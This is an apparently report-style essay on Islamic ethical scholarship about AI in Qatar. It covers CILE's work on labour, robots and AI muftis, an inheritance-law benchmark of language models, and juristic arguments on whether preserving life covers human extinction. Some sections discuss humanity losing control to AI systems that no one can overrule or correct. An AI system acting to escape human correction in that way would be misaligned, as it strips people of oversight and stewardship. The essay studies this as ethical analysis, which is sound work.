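Doha already has a centre with some of the people such a consortium would need. The Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) opened in January 2012 and belongs to Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU). Its scholars work on applied ethics in fields including medicine, food, migration and the media. They commit to drawing practical conclusions from the Quran, the Sunna and the higher objectives of Islam in CILE's short statement of purpose, *Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics*. HBKU describes the same aim in *Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE)* as reconciling laws with objectives and putting the science of the objectives to practical use.

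CILE's scholars have approached AI through ideas in Islamic law and theology that are narrower than the five objectives, such as the soul, legal responsibility, the worth of work, and the trust between a questioner and a scholar. CILE doesn't appear to have assessed how AI affects each of the five objectives, or to have published anything on human extinction or on people losing control of AI systems.

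The work on AI began when CILE (2021) held an internal seminar on the technology's foundations, uses and policies. Mohammed Ghaly, who heads the centre, has led most of the work since. He is a professor of Islam and biomedical ethics and, according to HBKU, trained at al-Azhar and Leiden.

### Whether work with AI is good work

In 2023 Ghaly published an article on work that AI assists or takes over. He drew three conditions for good work from the Islamic tradition: people should value work for its own sake, the occupation must be lawful, and the parties must treat one another well. None of these is among the five objectives, although one of the five, property, would have been an obvious starting point.

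The first condition draws on a long debate about earning a living. Theologians noted that God guarantees every creature its provision, but that birds and ants still have to go out and find theirs. Jurists required anyone able to work to earn enough for themselves and their dependants. Some Sufis objected that earning a living showed too little trust in God. Al-Muhasibi, a Sufi master who died in 857, answered that trust belongs to the heart, so a person can rely on God and work at the same time. Ghaly sides with the majority and concludes that no Muslim society could defend a policy of encouraging people to be idle, even if machines made them richer.

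A jurist who looked only at property would probably have approved of that policy, so Ghaly's starting point affects the conclusion. How much it rules out depends on what counts as work. He says people need work to please God, to give their lives meaning and to secure salvation, and raising children or studying the Quran might serve all three purposes. If machines earned everyone's living, the juristic duty to earn would also lose much of its purpose. Ghaly asks whether AI will make the Sufi minority's view more attractive.

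He is more worried about machines that replace workers than about machines that help them. A receptionist or courier who loses a job is unlikely to become a machine-learning engineer, so he does not accept that new jobs elsewhere make up for the loss. Islamic ethics gives the weak a stronger claim to protection, and he thinks displaced workers are owed both temporary income and a lasting chance of meaningful work.

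But Ghaly doesn't conclude that Muslims should reject the technology. He recounts how scribes in eighteenth-century Istanbul, who numbered between 20,000 and 90,000, protested against printing by carrying an empty coffin with their writing tools to the graveyard. Some scholars issued fatwas against printing the Quran and other religious books, but scholars later came to call printing a blessed practice. The story is good evidence that people can drop their objections to a technology over time, but weaker evidence about job displacement, because Ghaly does not say what became of the scribes.

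### Robots, statues and souls

In his April 2023 talk *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*, Ghaly named three challenges: the automation of ritual and fatwas, the question about souls that humanoid robots raise, and Gulf states' attempt to write AI principles that suit their own culture. He discussed the robots most fully in his article on work.

Between 2002 and 2013 the fatwa website Islamweb told Muslim engineers not to build robots in the shape of humans or animals. If they had to, they should leave off an essential part such as the head. The site reasoned by analogy from the ban on statues of living beings. Ghaly tests the analogy by looking for the ban's effective cause, and finds that jurists gave two reasons: that people might worship the statue, and that the sculptor imitates an act of creation that belongs to God.

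On worship, Ghaly points out that Muslim-majority countries have many statues of national figures and that these have not led anyone to idolatry. Al-Istakhri, a jurist who died in 940, thought the danger of idolatry had passed by his own time. Hanafi jurists held that such statues were merely reprehensible. The Islamweb fatwas mention neither view.

On imitation, Ghaly argues that the robot's real ancestor is the automaton, which engineers in the medieval Islamic world built without any outcry that he knows of. Al-Qarafi, the thirteenth-century jurist whom Kamali credits with adding honour to the objectives, upheld the ban on statues. But he also described a human-shaped machine that wished the Sultan a happy morning at the dawn prayer, and he built a similar one with a lion and two birds, though he admitted he could not make it speak.

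The argument about worship is strong and a good example of the check on effective causes that AbuTaleb and colleagues ask for. The argument about imitation is weaker. Al-Qarafi's machine could not talk, so a jurist can learn little from his clear conscience about it when judging a robot that can hold a conversation. Ghaly accepts that machines that mimic human thought will raise new difficulties.

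Ghaly is firmer that robots are things without souls. Jurists divide created things into those with souls, meaning humans and animals, and everything else. An animal's soul gives it claims on people, so its owner must feed and care for it. A plough has no such claims, even if it is the most expensive item in a farming contract. Ghaly gives robots the same status as a plough, so people may buy, sell and hire them, but cannot hold them liable for damage and do not owe them the respect due to a soul. He sets aside whether future systems might be conscious, on the grounds that only God can give a soul.

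That last step doesn't quite work, because parents don't give their child a soul either; on the Islamic view, God does. So even if only God gives souls, He might give one to something engineers had made. Ghaly also cites Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century theologian who linked the soul to sensation and voluntary movement, but a machine might one day seem to have both. Ghaly's better evidence is that he knows of no authoritative scholar, early or modern, who has attributed a soul to anything besides humans and animals, though the early scholars had never encountered a borderline case like such a machine.

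Ghaly leaves room for some duties towards robots. The Prophet said that excellence (ihsan) extends to all things, so a virtuous person, for the sake of their own character, would not mistreat a robot. Ghaly also asks scholars to draw finer distinctions among soulless things, since a robot that cares for the sick has value beyond its market price.

The Gulf states have made little use of ideas like these. Ghaly finds that Dubai's 2019 AI guidelines aim at universal ethics and hardly show how Islamic values would shape them. Qatar's national strategy of the same year calls for rules rooted in the local context, but contains only a passing remark on Islamic philosophy. The Saudi principles of 2022 endorse cultural values, with little explanation of how those values would change any of the principles.

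### Intellect, values and trust

In September 2024 CILE held an online winter school with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. CILE (2024) published a summary of the talks, including those by three of its own scholars.

Ghaly spoke about what remains unique to humans when engineers model neural networks on the brain. Islamic thought makes moral and religious accountability depend on the intellect, so a machine that reasons seems to encroach on what makes people answerable to God. His article on work contains a possible answer, since it says that legal responsibility requires being alive and human, among other conditions. A robot could therefore memorise the whole Quran, recite it better than any imam, and still not be fit to lead the prayer. On this view, intellect is necessary for legal responsibility but not sufficient, so humans would remain unique even if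 machines reasoned well.

Samer Rashwani, who teaches applied Islamic ethics at HBKU, said that AI has no consciousness in the human sense, but that its instructions reflect deliberate choices by its designers. He wanted those choices to draw on the values of justice, human dignity and stewardship. He also proposed limiting AI to collecting data and checking facts, so that people still make the ethical decisions.

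The two proposals are in tension. Ethical instructions matter less if a system only gathers facts, but if designers' values affect everything it produces, they also affect which facts it gathers and which claims it checks. A charity that asked such a system for facts about its applicants would therefore leave part of the decision to the designers.

Mutaz Alkhatib, a specialist in the methods and history of Islamic ethics, examined the idea of an AI mufti. Like AbuTaleb and colleagues two years later, he would let AI help spread rulings but not replace the scholar. His main concern was trust. He thought an AI mufti would make people lose their personal connection with a scholar and weaken the mufti's sense of responsibility. He also worried about opaque reasoning and biased data. As safeguards, he proposed human oversight, transparent algorithms, work to reduce bias, and keeping the human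 parts of the process.

People can trust a mufti to give the right answer, and they can also trust the mufti to care how the answer affects them and to stand behind it. Transparency and less bias would help with the first kind of trust. Only a human can supply the second, and an overseer who approves thousands of answers a day without meeting anyone would supply very little of it. Dubai's Virtual Ifta, an automated service launched in 2019, avoided much of this problem because its first phase covered only about two hundred questions on ritual prayer, where the answer rarely depends on the questioner's personal circumstances.

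### Testing models on inheritance law

CILE's scholars are also building their own AI system through the IslamGPT project, which Ghaly leads. Rashwani and Alkhatib are among the investigators, and a Qatari public funder is paying for the project from April 2024 to April 2027. According to CILE's *Transforming Islamic Studies in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the team will train a language model on classical and modern Arabic works and label every paragraph with details such as its author, discipline and genre. The system will then search by meaning and base its answers on the labelled documents, which should make fabrications less likely.

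In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025), members of the team tested seven existing models' knowledge of inheritance law with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. The subject suits a test because it combines legal rules with exact arithmetic. If a man leaves a father, a mother, a wife and four daughters, for example, the law gives each parent a sixth, the wife an eighth and the daughters two thirds between them. In twenty-fourths, that is 4 + 4 + 3 + 16, or 27, which is more than the whole estate. Jurists reduce every share in proportion by dividing the estate into 27 parts instead of 24, so the wife receives 3/27, or a ninth.

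Half of the questions were basic and half were advanced. Each had six possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 17 per cent.

| Model | Basic (%) | Advanced (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| LLaMA 3 | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
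| ALLaM | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

On the questions that all the weaker models got wrong, about half of the mistakes by ALLaM, Fanar and LLaMA were elementary, such as misclassifying an heir. Some models also supported their answers with verses that do not exist in the Quran, which is far worse for a Muslim reader than a wrong fraction.

All of these models date from 2025 or before, so the gap between their scores is of more interest than the scores themselves. The two best were general models with strong reasoning, while Fanar, in a version adapted to Islamic material, got fewer than half of the answers right. Fanar and ALLaM are also small models, and Bouchekif and colleagues think size may explain part of the gap, so the result doesn't show that specialisation is useless. But it does suggest that IslamGPT's labelled library may prove more valuable than its specialised training, because a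 strong general model could search the same library.

The team made the test's questions from fatwas on Islamweb, the site whose rulings on robots Ghaly himself criticised for leaving out other recognised opinions. Four experts reviewed the questions, and most of inheritance law is settled enough for the source not to matter. But where the schools disagree, as they do about a grandfather who inherits alongside siblings, a model that followed another school could lose marks. Participants at the winter school had asked Alkhatib how an AI mufti could preserve the diversity of the law, but the test cannot measure whether a model does this because it accepts only one answer to each question.

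### Accountability and the missing catastrophe

CILE's other recent work repeatedly addresses who is accountable for what a machine does. Ghaly was lead author of *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (2024), a report on medical accountability for the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH) in Doha. The panel that discussed the report took the position given in Zawya's headline, *Humans not AI are always accountable for healthcare decisions* (2024). In June 2025 Ghaly and several co-authors proposed the Gulf states as a global model for governing medical AI throughout its life cycle.

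In September 2025 HBKU held an international conference on AI and moral traditions. In his welcome message in CILE's *AI Ethics* (2025), Ghaly wrote that addressing the ethical challenges of AI takes more than calculating technical benefits and harms. The programme in HBKU's *AI Ethics* covers health, cities, security, education, finance and work, with plenary sessions on war and on the relationship between humans and machines. No session title mentions extinction or loss of control, though speakers may have raised either under another heading. According to Bernama's *Hamad Bin Khalifa University Conference Leads Global Dialogue* (2025), the conference ended with a call for a unified and culturally inclusive framework for AI. In November CILE announced a public lecture on AI weapons and the future of war ethics, the topic in its published programme closest to AI killing people on a large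 scale.

The focus on accountability may partly explain the gap. A rule that some human must always answer for a machine helps a court assign blame after a patient dies, but it is little use against a disaster that no court would survive. Yet if someone must always be able to answer for what a system does, then nobody should deploy a system that no one could correct or stop. CILE's scholars do not seem to have drawn this implication, which would provide an argument against losing control of AI without relying on a forecast of extinction or the objective of preserving life.

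### Elmahjub's two readings of benefit

Ezieddin Elmahjub, a legal scholar at Qatar University, works at a more general level than CILE. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), he criticizes people who set norms for AI for relying mostly on Western ethics. He proposes pluralist benchmarks (standards for judging AI that draw on more than one moral tradition) and sets out what the Islamic tradition could contribute.

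Elmahjub takes benefit as his guide and defines it as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with the divine will. Al-Ghazali had tied benefit to the five objectives, but Elmahjub's definition is wider. A jurist who used it would still need a way to find out what the divine will favours, and for this Elmahjub points to texts and other sources. The objectives could also serve this purpose, but benefit comes first in his definition.

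Elmahjub then argues that two readings of benefit coexist in Islamic jurisprudence. On the welfarist reading, benefit is how well people's lives go, and a jurist could tell a government to build AI infrastructure because it would do the most good. On the duty-based reading, people have obligations that even a large gain doesn't cancel. Elmahjub says this reading rejects utility as the *sole* measure of value. So a jurist who adopts it may still consider consequences, but must also consider something else.

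He lists autonomy, privacy, fairness and transparency as the values that AI puts at risk, and his two readings could lead to different judgments on each. Suppose a health ministry wants to train a diagnostic model on every patient's records without asking them. A welfarist could approve if the model would save enough lives and the ministry kept the data secure. A jurist who started from duty could cite the Quran's ban on spying (49:12) and insist on consent, even if that made the model worse. The readings could also conflict on autonomy, over an app that manipulates people into taking their medicine; on fairness, over a lending model that is accurate overall but unfair to one group; and on transparency, over an opaque system that outperforms one whose reasoning people can follow.

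This kind of pluralism describes the tradition fairly, since jurists have long disagreed about how much scope to give benefit. But two ministry officials could apply it, reach opposite decisions about the records, and each call theirs Islamic. To settle the matter, they would need a rule for when duty limits utility, such as whenever a clear text applies. AbuTaleb and colleagues include such a rule in their red lines, though it is not obvious that a ban on spying would also prohibit training a model.

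Amana Raquib, who had written a book on the objectives and technology, responded in the same volume of the journal with a six-page *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023). In his reply, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub sorted her criticisms into four areas: the meaning of benefit, the understanding of AI across disciplines, the account of standard Islamic values, and the use of jurisprudence to assess technologies. Her criticism about benefit fits the framework she had published a year earlier, which rejects weighing consequences by any standard except the objectives.

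### A framework built on virtue

Raquib wrote that framework with Channa, Zubair and Qadir. They think people usually judge AI too late and too narrowly. Developers assume a product is acceptable until someone shows it does harm, and critics then examine each product by itself. Neither group asks why anyone should build a product, or notices how many products together change what people value. By the time the effects are clear, they may be impossible to undo. Raquib and her co-authors also distrust utility calculations, because the results depend on the biases of whoever does them.

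Raquib and her co-authors combine the objectives with virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms. Designers, officials and users can use the five objectives to decide which goods AI should serve, and the virtues give them the character to pursue those goods even when it is less profitable. The American philosopher Shannon Vallor had already proposed twelve virtues for a technological age, including honesty, self-control and humility. Raquib and her co-authors find her list useful but think it lacks an account of human nature, so they add one from Islam. They place the virtues under the objective of preserving religion, as part of purifying the self.

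They also draw on Taha Abderrahmane, who wanted moral and spiritual values ranked highest. They adopt his idea that modern people, when their self-love is greatest, hand themselves over to technology and the market while believing they are in control. They suggest that a society of virtuous people would have less need for many AI systems, especially those that substitute for human care.

The worked examples from Raquib and her co-authors are less convincing than their diagnosis of the problem. They class the speed of AI medical diagnosis as a refinement, because it merely improves the process of saving lives, and weigh it against the risk of misdiagnosis, which threatens a necessity. But a fast diagnosis may save the life of someone who has sepsis or lives in a district without a doctor. AbuTaleb and colleagues' classification of access to fatwas as a refinement has the same weakness. Raquib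 and her co-authors add a sensible condition, that doctors should avoid the system if it endangers lives significantly more than a human doctor would. With that condition, though, the decision depends on the error rates and very little on the ranks.

Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and judges consider the score when sentencing. Raquib and her co-authors would prohibit this by blocking the means, since a wrong sentence could ruin a life, but here they do not compare the software with human judges. Judges also pass wrong sentences without software, so if the mere possibility of a wrong sentence were enough, the same reasoning would close the courts. A jurist would have to show that the software makes wrong sentences more common, or harder to detect and appeal. It may well make them harder to detect and appeal, since defendants often cannot find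 out how a score was produced.

In December 2021 Raquib and Qadir helped convene a conference on Islamic ethics and AI in Lahore. The participants agreed that in new fields avoiding harm should take priority over seeking benefit, but that certain or highly probable harms and benefits should count for more than speculative ones. The second point would have improved the sentencing example. They also agreed that the large technology companies run platforms with more users than most countries have citizens, and that national and international institutions must make them serve everyone. Elmahjub's two readings of benefit don't lead directly to this conclusion, because they concern what is good, not who has the power to decide it.

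Elmahjub's approach accounts better for what is lost when a technology is refused. On his welfarist reading, the lives that a banned diagnostic system would have saved count against the ban. Raquib and her co-authors could make the same argument, since the objectives include securing life as well as preventing its loss, but they nearly always use the objectives to find harms.

In *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, Elmahjub and Qadir (2023) compare Islamic and Western approaches to how a self-driving car should act when a crash is unavoidable. This question assumes that such cars will be used, whereas Raquib and her co-authors, including Qadir, had earlier asked whether society should want them at all. They doubted that the cars were certain to reduce accidents, and argued that driving also teaches people responsibility and empathy. They wrote that self-driving cars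 might prevent deaths on the road, but not the deaths that the same drivers cause elsewhere through their anger.

Few engineers would have thought of that objection. But they put the virtues under religion, which usually heads the list of objectives, so a strict ranking could place a driver's moral education above the lives of the people she might hit. They surely don't intend this. People can learn patience in many places other than a car, so if self-driving cars did turn out to be safer, the loss to character would be a reason to teach patience elsewhere.

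## Whether preserving life includes the survival of humanity

The scholars in Qatar have not applied the preservation of life to human extinction, and no jurist appears to have set out in full how the one would lead to the other. The materials for an argument exist, though. It would run as follows:

1. Preserving life is a necessity, an interest of the highest rank.
2. It covers humanity as a whole as well as each individual.
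3. It covers people who have not yet been born.
4. So whatever could end humanity threatens a necessity.

How probable the end has to be before anyone must act is a separate matter. The argument concerns only what would be lost.

The closest published attempt is *Obligations to Future Generations* (2012) by Musa Furber, a Shafi'i jurist licensed to issue fatwas by Egypt's mufti Ali Gomaa. Furber argues that the law's purposes presuppose the survival of humanity and oblige each generation to provide for later ones. He has in mind natural resources, wealth and religious learning, and does not discuss AI. He also believes that the sharia contains only the foundations of such duties, and that scholars have yet to build on them.

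The first premise is the least controversial. Ibn Ashur, in Yusuf's translation, defined a necessity as something essential to the community "both collectively and individually", without which its social order cannot work properly. In a passage that Furber quotes, he explains that the community's condition would come to resemble that of livestock. He didn't mean that it would die out, which he said even the most savage nations had avoided, but he adds that this condition can end in annihilation if people kill one another or a hostile nation conquers them. Extinction is therefore far worse than the harm needed to make an interest a necessity.

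### From one life to the whole species

The classical rules about life deal with individuals. They allow retribution for the killing of a particular person, let a starving traveller eat carrion, and forbid suicide. A jurist could apply them all without asking whether there will be people in a thousand years. This is only weak evidence against the second premise, because until recently nobody could have ended humanity. Furber quotes the philosopher Stephen Bickham, who wrote that there had never been enough people, or advanced enough technology, to do permanent damage on a large scale. Ibn Ashur offered another explanation, that the law paid little attention to the necessities because people had guarded them by instinct since ancient times.

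Quran 5:32, the obvious text to cite for the premise, supports it only a little. In the verse, God tells the Children of Israel that killing one person, unless for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, is like killing all of humanity, and that saving one is like saving all. Taken literally, this would give a jurist no more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a single murder, so the comparison makes better sense as a way of conveying how serious it is to kill one person. The comparison depends on destroying humanity being terrible, but it doesn't establish that humanity is something to protect over and above its members.

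Quran 2:205 comes closer to addressing human survival. It condemns a man who goes about the land spreading corruption and destroying crops and offspring. A population needs both to continue, so he harms people collectively. The verse's word for offspring, *nasl*, is also the word al-Ghazali used for progeny in his list of objectives. But the man ruins a land, not the whole earth. He also does so deliberately, whereas engineers who built a fatal AI system would probably have meant no harm.

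The most direct support comes from Ibn Ashur's discussion of lineage. If preserving lineage means keeping procreation from stopping, he considers it plainly a necessity, equal to the preservation of lives, because without children to replace its members the species would dwindle and disappear. In the *Treatise*, he also describes the protection of life and the protection of progeny as two expressions of a single right to existence, which all human beings share as children of Adam. This answers a possible worry that the necessities concern only the Muslim community.

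He reads the preservation of life broadly too. Earlier jurists had illustrated it with retribution, but he thinks that is its weakest form because it comes after the victim is dead. For him the most important form is preventing deaths, such as by resisting contagious disease. This reading suits people worried about AI. But he includes people in general because the world is made up of individuals, each of whom contributes something to it. Judging from the passage about life alone, then, the interest of humanity could be just the sum of its members' interests.

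Ibn Ashur never listed the existence of the species as a separate objective, but he did write that the law aims at the well-being of the whole species as well as of individuals. Furber infers from this that the species must continue to exist. That doesn't follow, because the law could aim at the well-being of whatever people exist without requiring that any exist. Similarly, a hospital's purpose is to heal the sick, but it has no duty to ensure that there will always be sick people. Furber doesn't need the inference, since the passage on lineage already treats the disappearance of the species as the loss of a necessity.

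Furber classes duties to future generations as communal obligations (*fard kifaya*), which also supports the argument. This category determines who must act but not what they must protect, so it can't prove the second premise, though it is useful once someone accepts that premise. Ibn Ashur distinguished benefits that need everyone's cooperation, such as preserving life, from those that a few people can secure, such as rescuing a drowning man or putting out a fire. Both kinds of duty could apply to dangerous AI. A few specialists could develop ways to detect a dangerous system, but if any one laboratory could build a system that ended humanity, every laboratory would have to refrain from building one.

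### One harm or billions of deaths

An AI system that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, so a jurist who cared only about individuals would have to oppose it even if he rejected the second and third premises. For this kind of extinction, those premises only help explain why it would be worse than the deaths alone.

Suppose an engineered virus made everyone on earth infertile and had no other effect. Nobody would die early, so releasing it would not clearly break any classical rule about killing, yet humanity would be gone in little more than a century. If preserving life covers only the living, that objective doesn't explain what went wrong. The objective of preserving progeny does, at least as Ibn Ashur understood it. By contrast, if a disaster killed nearly everyone but left a few thousand people on remote islands, almost as many people would die as if it had killed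 everyone, but procreation could go on.

So there is a good case for treating extinction as a harm in addition to the deaths. The case becomes stronger if the other objectives are included, because no one would be left to pray, learn or own anything. But it depends largely on the fourth objective, preserving progeny, rather than on preserving life. Someone who took the fourth objective to mean only that people should know their own fathers would find little in it about extinction, and would have to base the case against extinction on the deaths.

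### Survival without control

Existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For example, people might hand over their economies, courts and armies to AI systems until nobody could overrule them. If the systems then kept everyone healthy and well fed, it would be hard to call this a failure to preserve life in the classical sense, which refers to the physical life that killing ends and food sustains.

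Ibn Ashur's comparison with livestock fits the case much better. Well-kept cattle are alive, healthy and numerous, but a community living like them would have lost a necessity by his definition. This extends his idea, since he may well have had lawlessness in mind rather than comfortable dependence. His account of freedom fits even better. He describes freedom, in its first sense, as the ability of rational adults to manage their own affairs without depending on anyone else's consent, and slavery as the inability to act without a master's permission. He notes that captors who spared their prisoners' lives would enslave them, so he plainly thought people could keep their lives and lose their freedom.

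He makes an exception for contractual restrictions, such as those between spouses or business partners, because people accept them voluntarily and for their own benefit. A defender of rule by AI could appeal to this exception if people had welcomed the systems. The appeal would be reasonable as long as those people could end the arrangement. It would fail for their grandchildren, who would be born under an arrangement they had never accepted and could not leave.

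A jurist could treat this as a loss of freedom, which Ibn Ashur made a separate objective, or as a loss of life in his wider sense of the word. A jurist who kept to the classical five objectives would have to take the second route, which requires a very broad reading of "life". Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* focuses instead on the erosion of stewardship, the role of caring for the earth that God gave to human beings, and contrasts this with the fear that AI will overthrow humanity. That contrast is too sharp, because people who could no longer correct the systems that ran the world would have lost their stewardship whether they had been overthrown or had simply stopped paying attention.

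### People who do not yet exist

Furber himself raises a difficulty with the third premise. Jurists restrict the preservation of life to people whose lives are inviolable, which excludes convicted murderers, for example. Inviolability scarcely applies to people who might exist in the future. Furber thinks it more logical to include everyone who may come to exist, and cites the Prophet's saying that every child is born in a natural state of faith. But the saying concerns children who are born, and after extinction no children would be born.

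The difficulty affects much of the other evidence. Muslims who favour longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, cite many of the same texts as Furber. These texts support two different claims: that people should leave later generations in a good position, and that there should be later generations.

The evidence for the first claim is good. After the conquest of Iraq, the caliph Umar declined to divide its farmland among the soldiers as spoils, because nothing would then be left for later generations. In Jerusalem, he refused the patriarch's invitation to pray inside the Church of the Holy Sepulchre, in case later Muslims used his prayer as a reason to seize it. His refusal protected future Christians. Both stories show that the interests of people not yet born can outweigh a benefit to the living. But Umar could assume that future farmers and worshippers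 would exist, and considered only what they would inherit.

Two sayings of the Prophet that longtermists cite offer weaker support. In one, he calls people who saw him and believed blessed, and calls people blessed seven times over if they believe without having seen him. This praises faith without sight, and it already applied to people born a few years after his death. In the other, he encourages marriage and says that he will be proud of his community's great numbers. That comes closer to the second claim, since it treats the existence of more people as good, but he was speaking of Muslims and did not indicate how much their existence should count against the needs of the living. Longtermists usually hold that future people matter just as much as present ones, which none of these texts states.

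The best evidence for the second claim is a story about the day the Prophet described as his hardest. The people he had called to Islam had rejected him, and an angel offered to crush the Meccans between two mountains. He declined because he hoped that God would bring forth from their descendants people who would worship Him alone, and those descendants could not have existed if he had accepted.

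The precedent is striking but narrow. Furber dismisses another appeal to scripture, by the Saudi scholar Abu Bakr Bagader and colleagues, because their verse about God providing for the earth's creatures states a fact rather than a command. By the same standard, the Prophet expressed a hope and did not impose a duty. He also hoped specifically for worshippers. In Quran 71:26–27, Noah also reasons from the character of people not yet born, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He asks God to leave no disbeliever alive on earth because their children would be wicked and ungrateful too. Together, the two passages suggest that future people matter, but they don't show that having more of them is always better.

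Al-Shatibi's rule that a jurist must consider where an act will lead could extend concern further into the future. Furber finds two obstacles: al-Shatibi's examples involve soon and direct consequences for individuals, and the more distant a generation is, the less likely it is to exist. Furber adds that if the living had to share a fixed stock of resources with an unknown number of descendants, they might have to live on bare necessities. This last problem is much smaller for extinction, because humanity's survival, unlike oil, isn't used up when one generation benefits from it, so it doesn't have to be divided among generations.

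Some classical jurists would have disliked this question because it is hypothetical. Ibn Ashur reports that Malik ibn Anas, the founder of the Maliki school, told people who asked about hypothetical cases to leave them until they happened. That was sensible advice about sales and inheritances, but it does not work for human extinction, because no jurist would be left to give a ruling.

One argument may avoid the difficulty about people who do not exist. *Modern Technology, Preventive Ethics, and the Human Condition* takes up the German philosopher Hans Jonas's question of why anyone should have obligations to future generations, and answers that human beings are God's trustees on earth, with the task of improving life there. A trustee who ruins an estate wrongs its owner, even if the heirs are never born. On this view, the duty to keep humanity going is owed to God, so it doesn't depend on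 whether possible people have rights. It doesn't depend on the third premise either, but it rests on stewardship rather than on the objective of preserving life.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that if humanity chose to die out, it would wrong the forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because their sacrifices would become less worthwhile. A Muslim version of this argument could start from the religious endowment (*waqf*), whose founder gives up property so that its income can serve others in perpetuity. Jurists have long respected the founder's purpose after his death. If nobody were left to drink from a well endowed for all travellers, its founder's purpose would fail.

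### A Thomist parallel

Most philosophical arguments about extinction begin by adding up future lives. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, calculates that if ten billion people at a time lived hundred-year lives for another billion years, there would be 100 million billion of them. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a billion people for certain. A reviewer of the longtermist William MacAskill's work, writing in *Critical Muslim*, welcomed the long view but did not trust many of the conclusions. For readers with similar doubts, Riedener offers an argument that extinction matters enormously based on the theology of Thomas Aquinas instead of a count of future lives.

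He considers the case in which people cause their own extinction and no other intelligence replaces them, and makes three points. The first is that humanity has a natural purpose, which includes having and raising children. Aquinas gives the duty to procreate to the multitude, so individuals may remain celibate, but if everyone failed to procreate, the failure would be complete and irreversible. This duty is close to a communal obligation to preserve progeny, and Ibn Ashur's texts support it about as well as Aquinas's do.

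The second concerns pride. Aquinas reserves decisions about life and death for God. If people died out because they couldn't control a technology they had made, they would have overestimated their own powers and decided, in effect, whether billions would ever live. The Quran condemns the same kind of presumption in 2:258, where a king who disputes with Abraham boasts that he too gives life and causes death.

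Riedener's third point is that humans alone among earthly creatures are made in God's image, so the universe would lose its most valuable part if they died out. The Islamic parallel is looser here. In the Quran, God honours the children of Adam above much of creation (17:70), but also warns people that he could remove them and bring a new creation in their place (35:16). Muslims could therefore accept that humanity has great worth without believing that creation would be permanently poorer without it. However, the warning is about what God may do, so people can't take it as permission to end humanity themselves.

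Riedener argues that engineers who caused extinction by accident would still be at fault, even though they didn't intend it. He compares them to a driver who speeds over a crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time. The driver doesn't mean to kill anyone, but is at fault for failing to take due care. Riedener therefore treats avoiding extinction as a strict duty, which nobody can discharge by giving generously to the poor instead.

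Riedener may be claiming too much here. He relies on the doctrine of double effect, which lets people risk a bad outcome if the good they intend is proportionate to it and they have no safer way to achieve that good. Judging proportion is a form of weighing. Riedener can still say that safety research and international agreements would reduce the risk while giving up few of technology's benefits, and where that is so, the duty is clear. Where safety would mean giving up a cure for thousands of people, his argument has the same problem as the Islamic method of balancing.

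Riedener leaves open whether it would be a loss if a higher form of intelligence replaced humanity. *Answering Divine Love* (2023) addresses a related question about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in intelligence and power. When God announced that He would place a steward on earth, the angels asked why He would create a being that would cause corruption and shed blood. Premodern Sunni commentators answered that humans had special knowledge and the role of steward. According to *Answering Divine Love*, a superintelligence would take away both distinctions. Not all Muslim writers take forecasts of superintelligence at face value. Future of Life Institute's *The Future and the Artificial* stresses the changes existing AI has already brought, whether or not the predictions come true.

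The article draws on the mystic Ibn al-Arabi, who died in 1240, and bases human distinctiveness on the ability to respond to God's love. People do this partly by imitating divine virtues that defy ordinary logic, and partly through their fragility and need. A powerful machine could do little of either at present, but the article describes both as areas where AI needs to make progress, which suggests that AI might one day succeed. Human distinctiveness would then be an uncertain reason for preserving humanity. The objective of progeny is a more secure reason, because even a machine that loved God perfectly would not be anyone's child.

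### The objection from revelation

Many Muslims would find the argument misplaced, because they believe God has revealed how human history ends. The Quran says that only God knows when the Hour, the end of the world, will come (7:187). Hadiths describe signs that will come first, including a false messiah, the return of Jesus, Gog and Magog, and the sun rising in the west. On this view, people must still be alive when these signs appear.

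In a hadith in *Sahih Muslim*, one of the two collections that Sunnis trust most, the Prophet reports that he asked God not to destroy his community by a general famine or let an outside enemy wipe it out. God granted both requests and promised that no such enemy would succeed, even if people from every region joined forces. In other hadiths, the Prophet says that a group of Muslims will hold to the truth until God's command comes, and that the Hour will overtake the most wicked of people.

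Taken together, these texts imply that if the signs have not appeared, neither an AI system nor an asteroid can kill everyone next year. To a believer who reads them this way, spending money to prevent extinction seems unnecessary, because God has promised that it will not happen. It might even show a lack of trust in Him.

The usual reply to fatalism is a story about Umar. On his way to Syria, he learned that plague had broken out there, consulted his companions and turned back. The commander Abu Ubayda asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree. Umar answered that he was fleeing from God's decree to God's decree, and compared himself to a man who may graze his camels on the green side of a valley or the barren side. Whichever side the man chooses, God has decreed it, but he would be foolish to choose the barren one. Ibn Ashur cites Umar's decision to turn back as an example of preserving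 life.

The story is a complete answer to anyone who thinks that precautions are useless because God decides everything. Riedener makes the same point by observing that Christians who believe in providence still check their brakes. But neither example answers the strongest form of the objection from revelation, because the objector claims to have a promise from God. Umar had no promise that the plague would spare his army, and Christian drivers have none that their brakes will hold.

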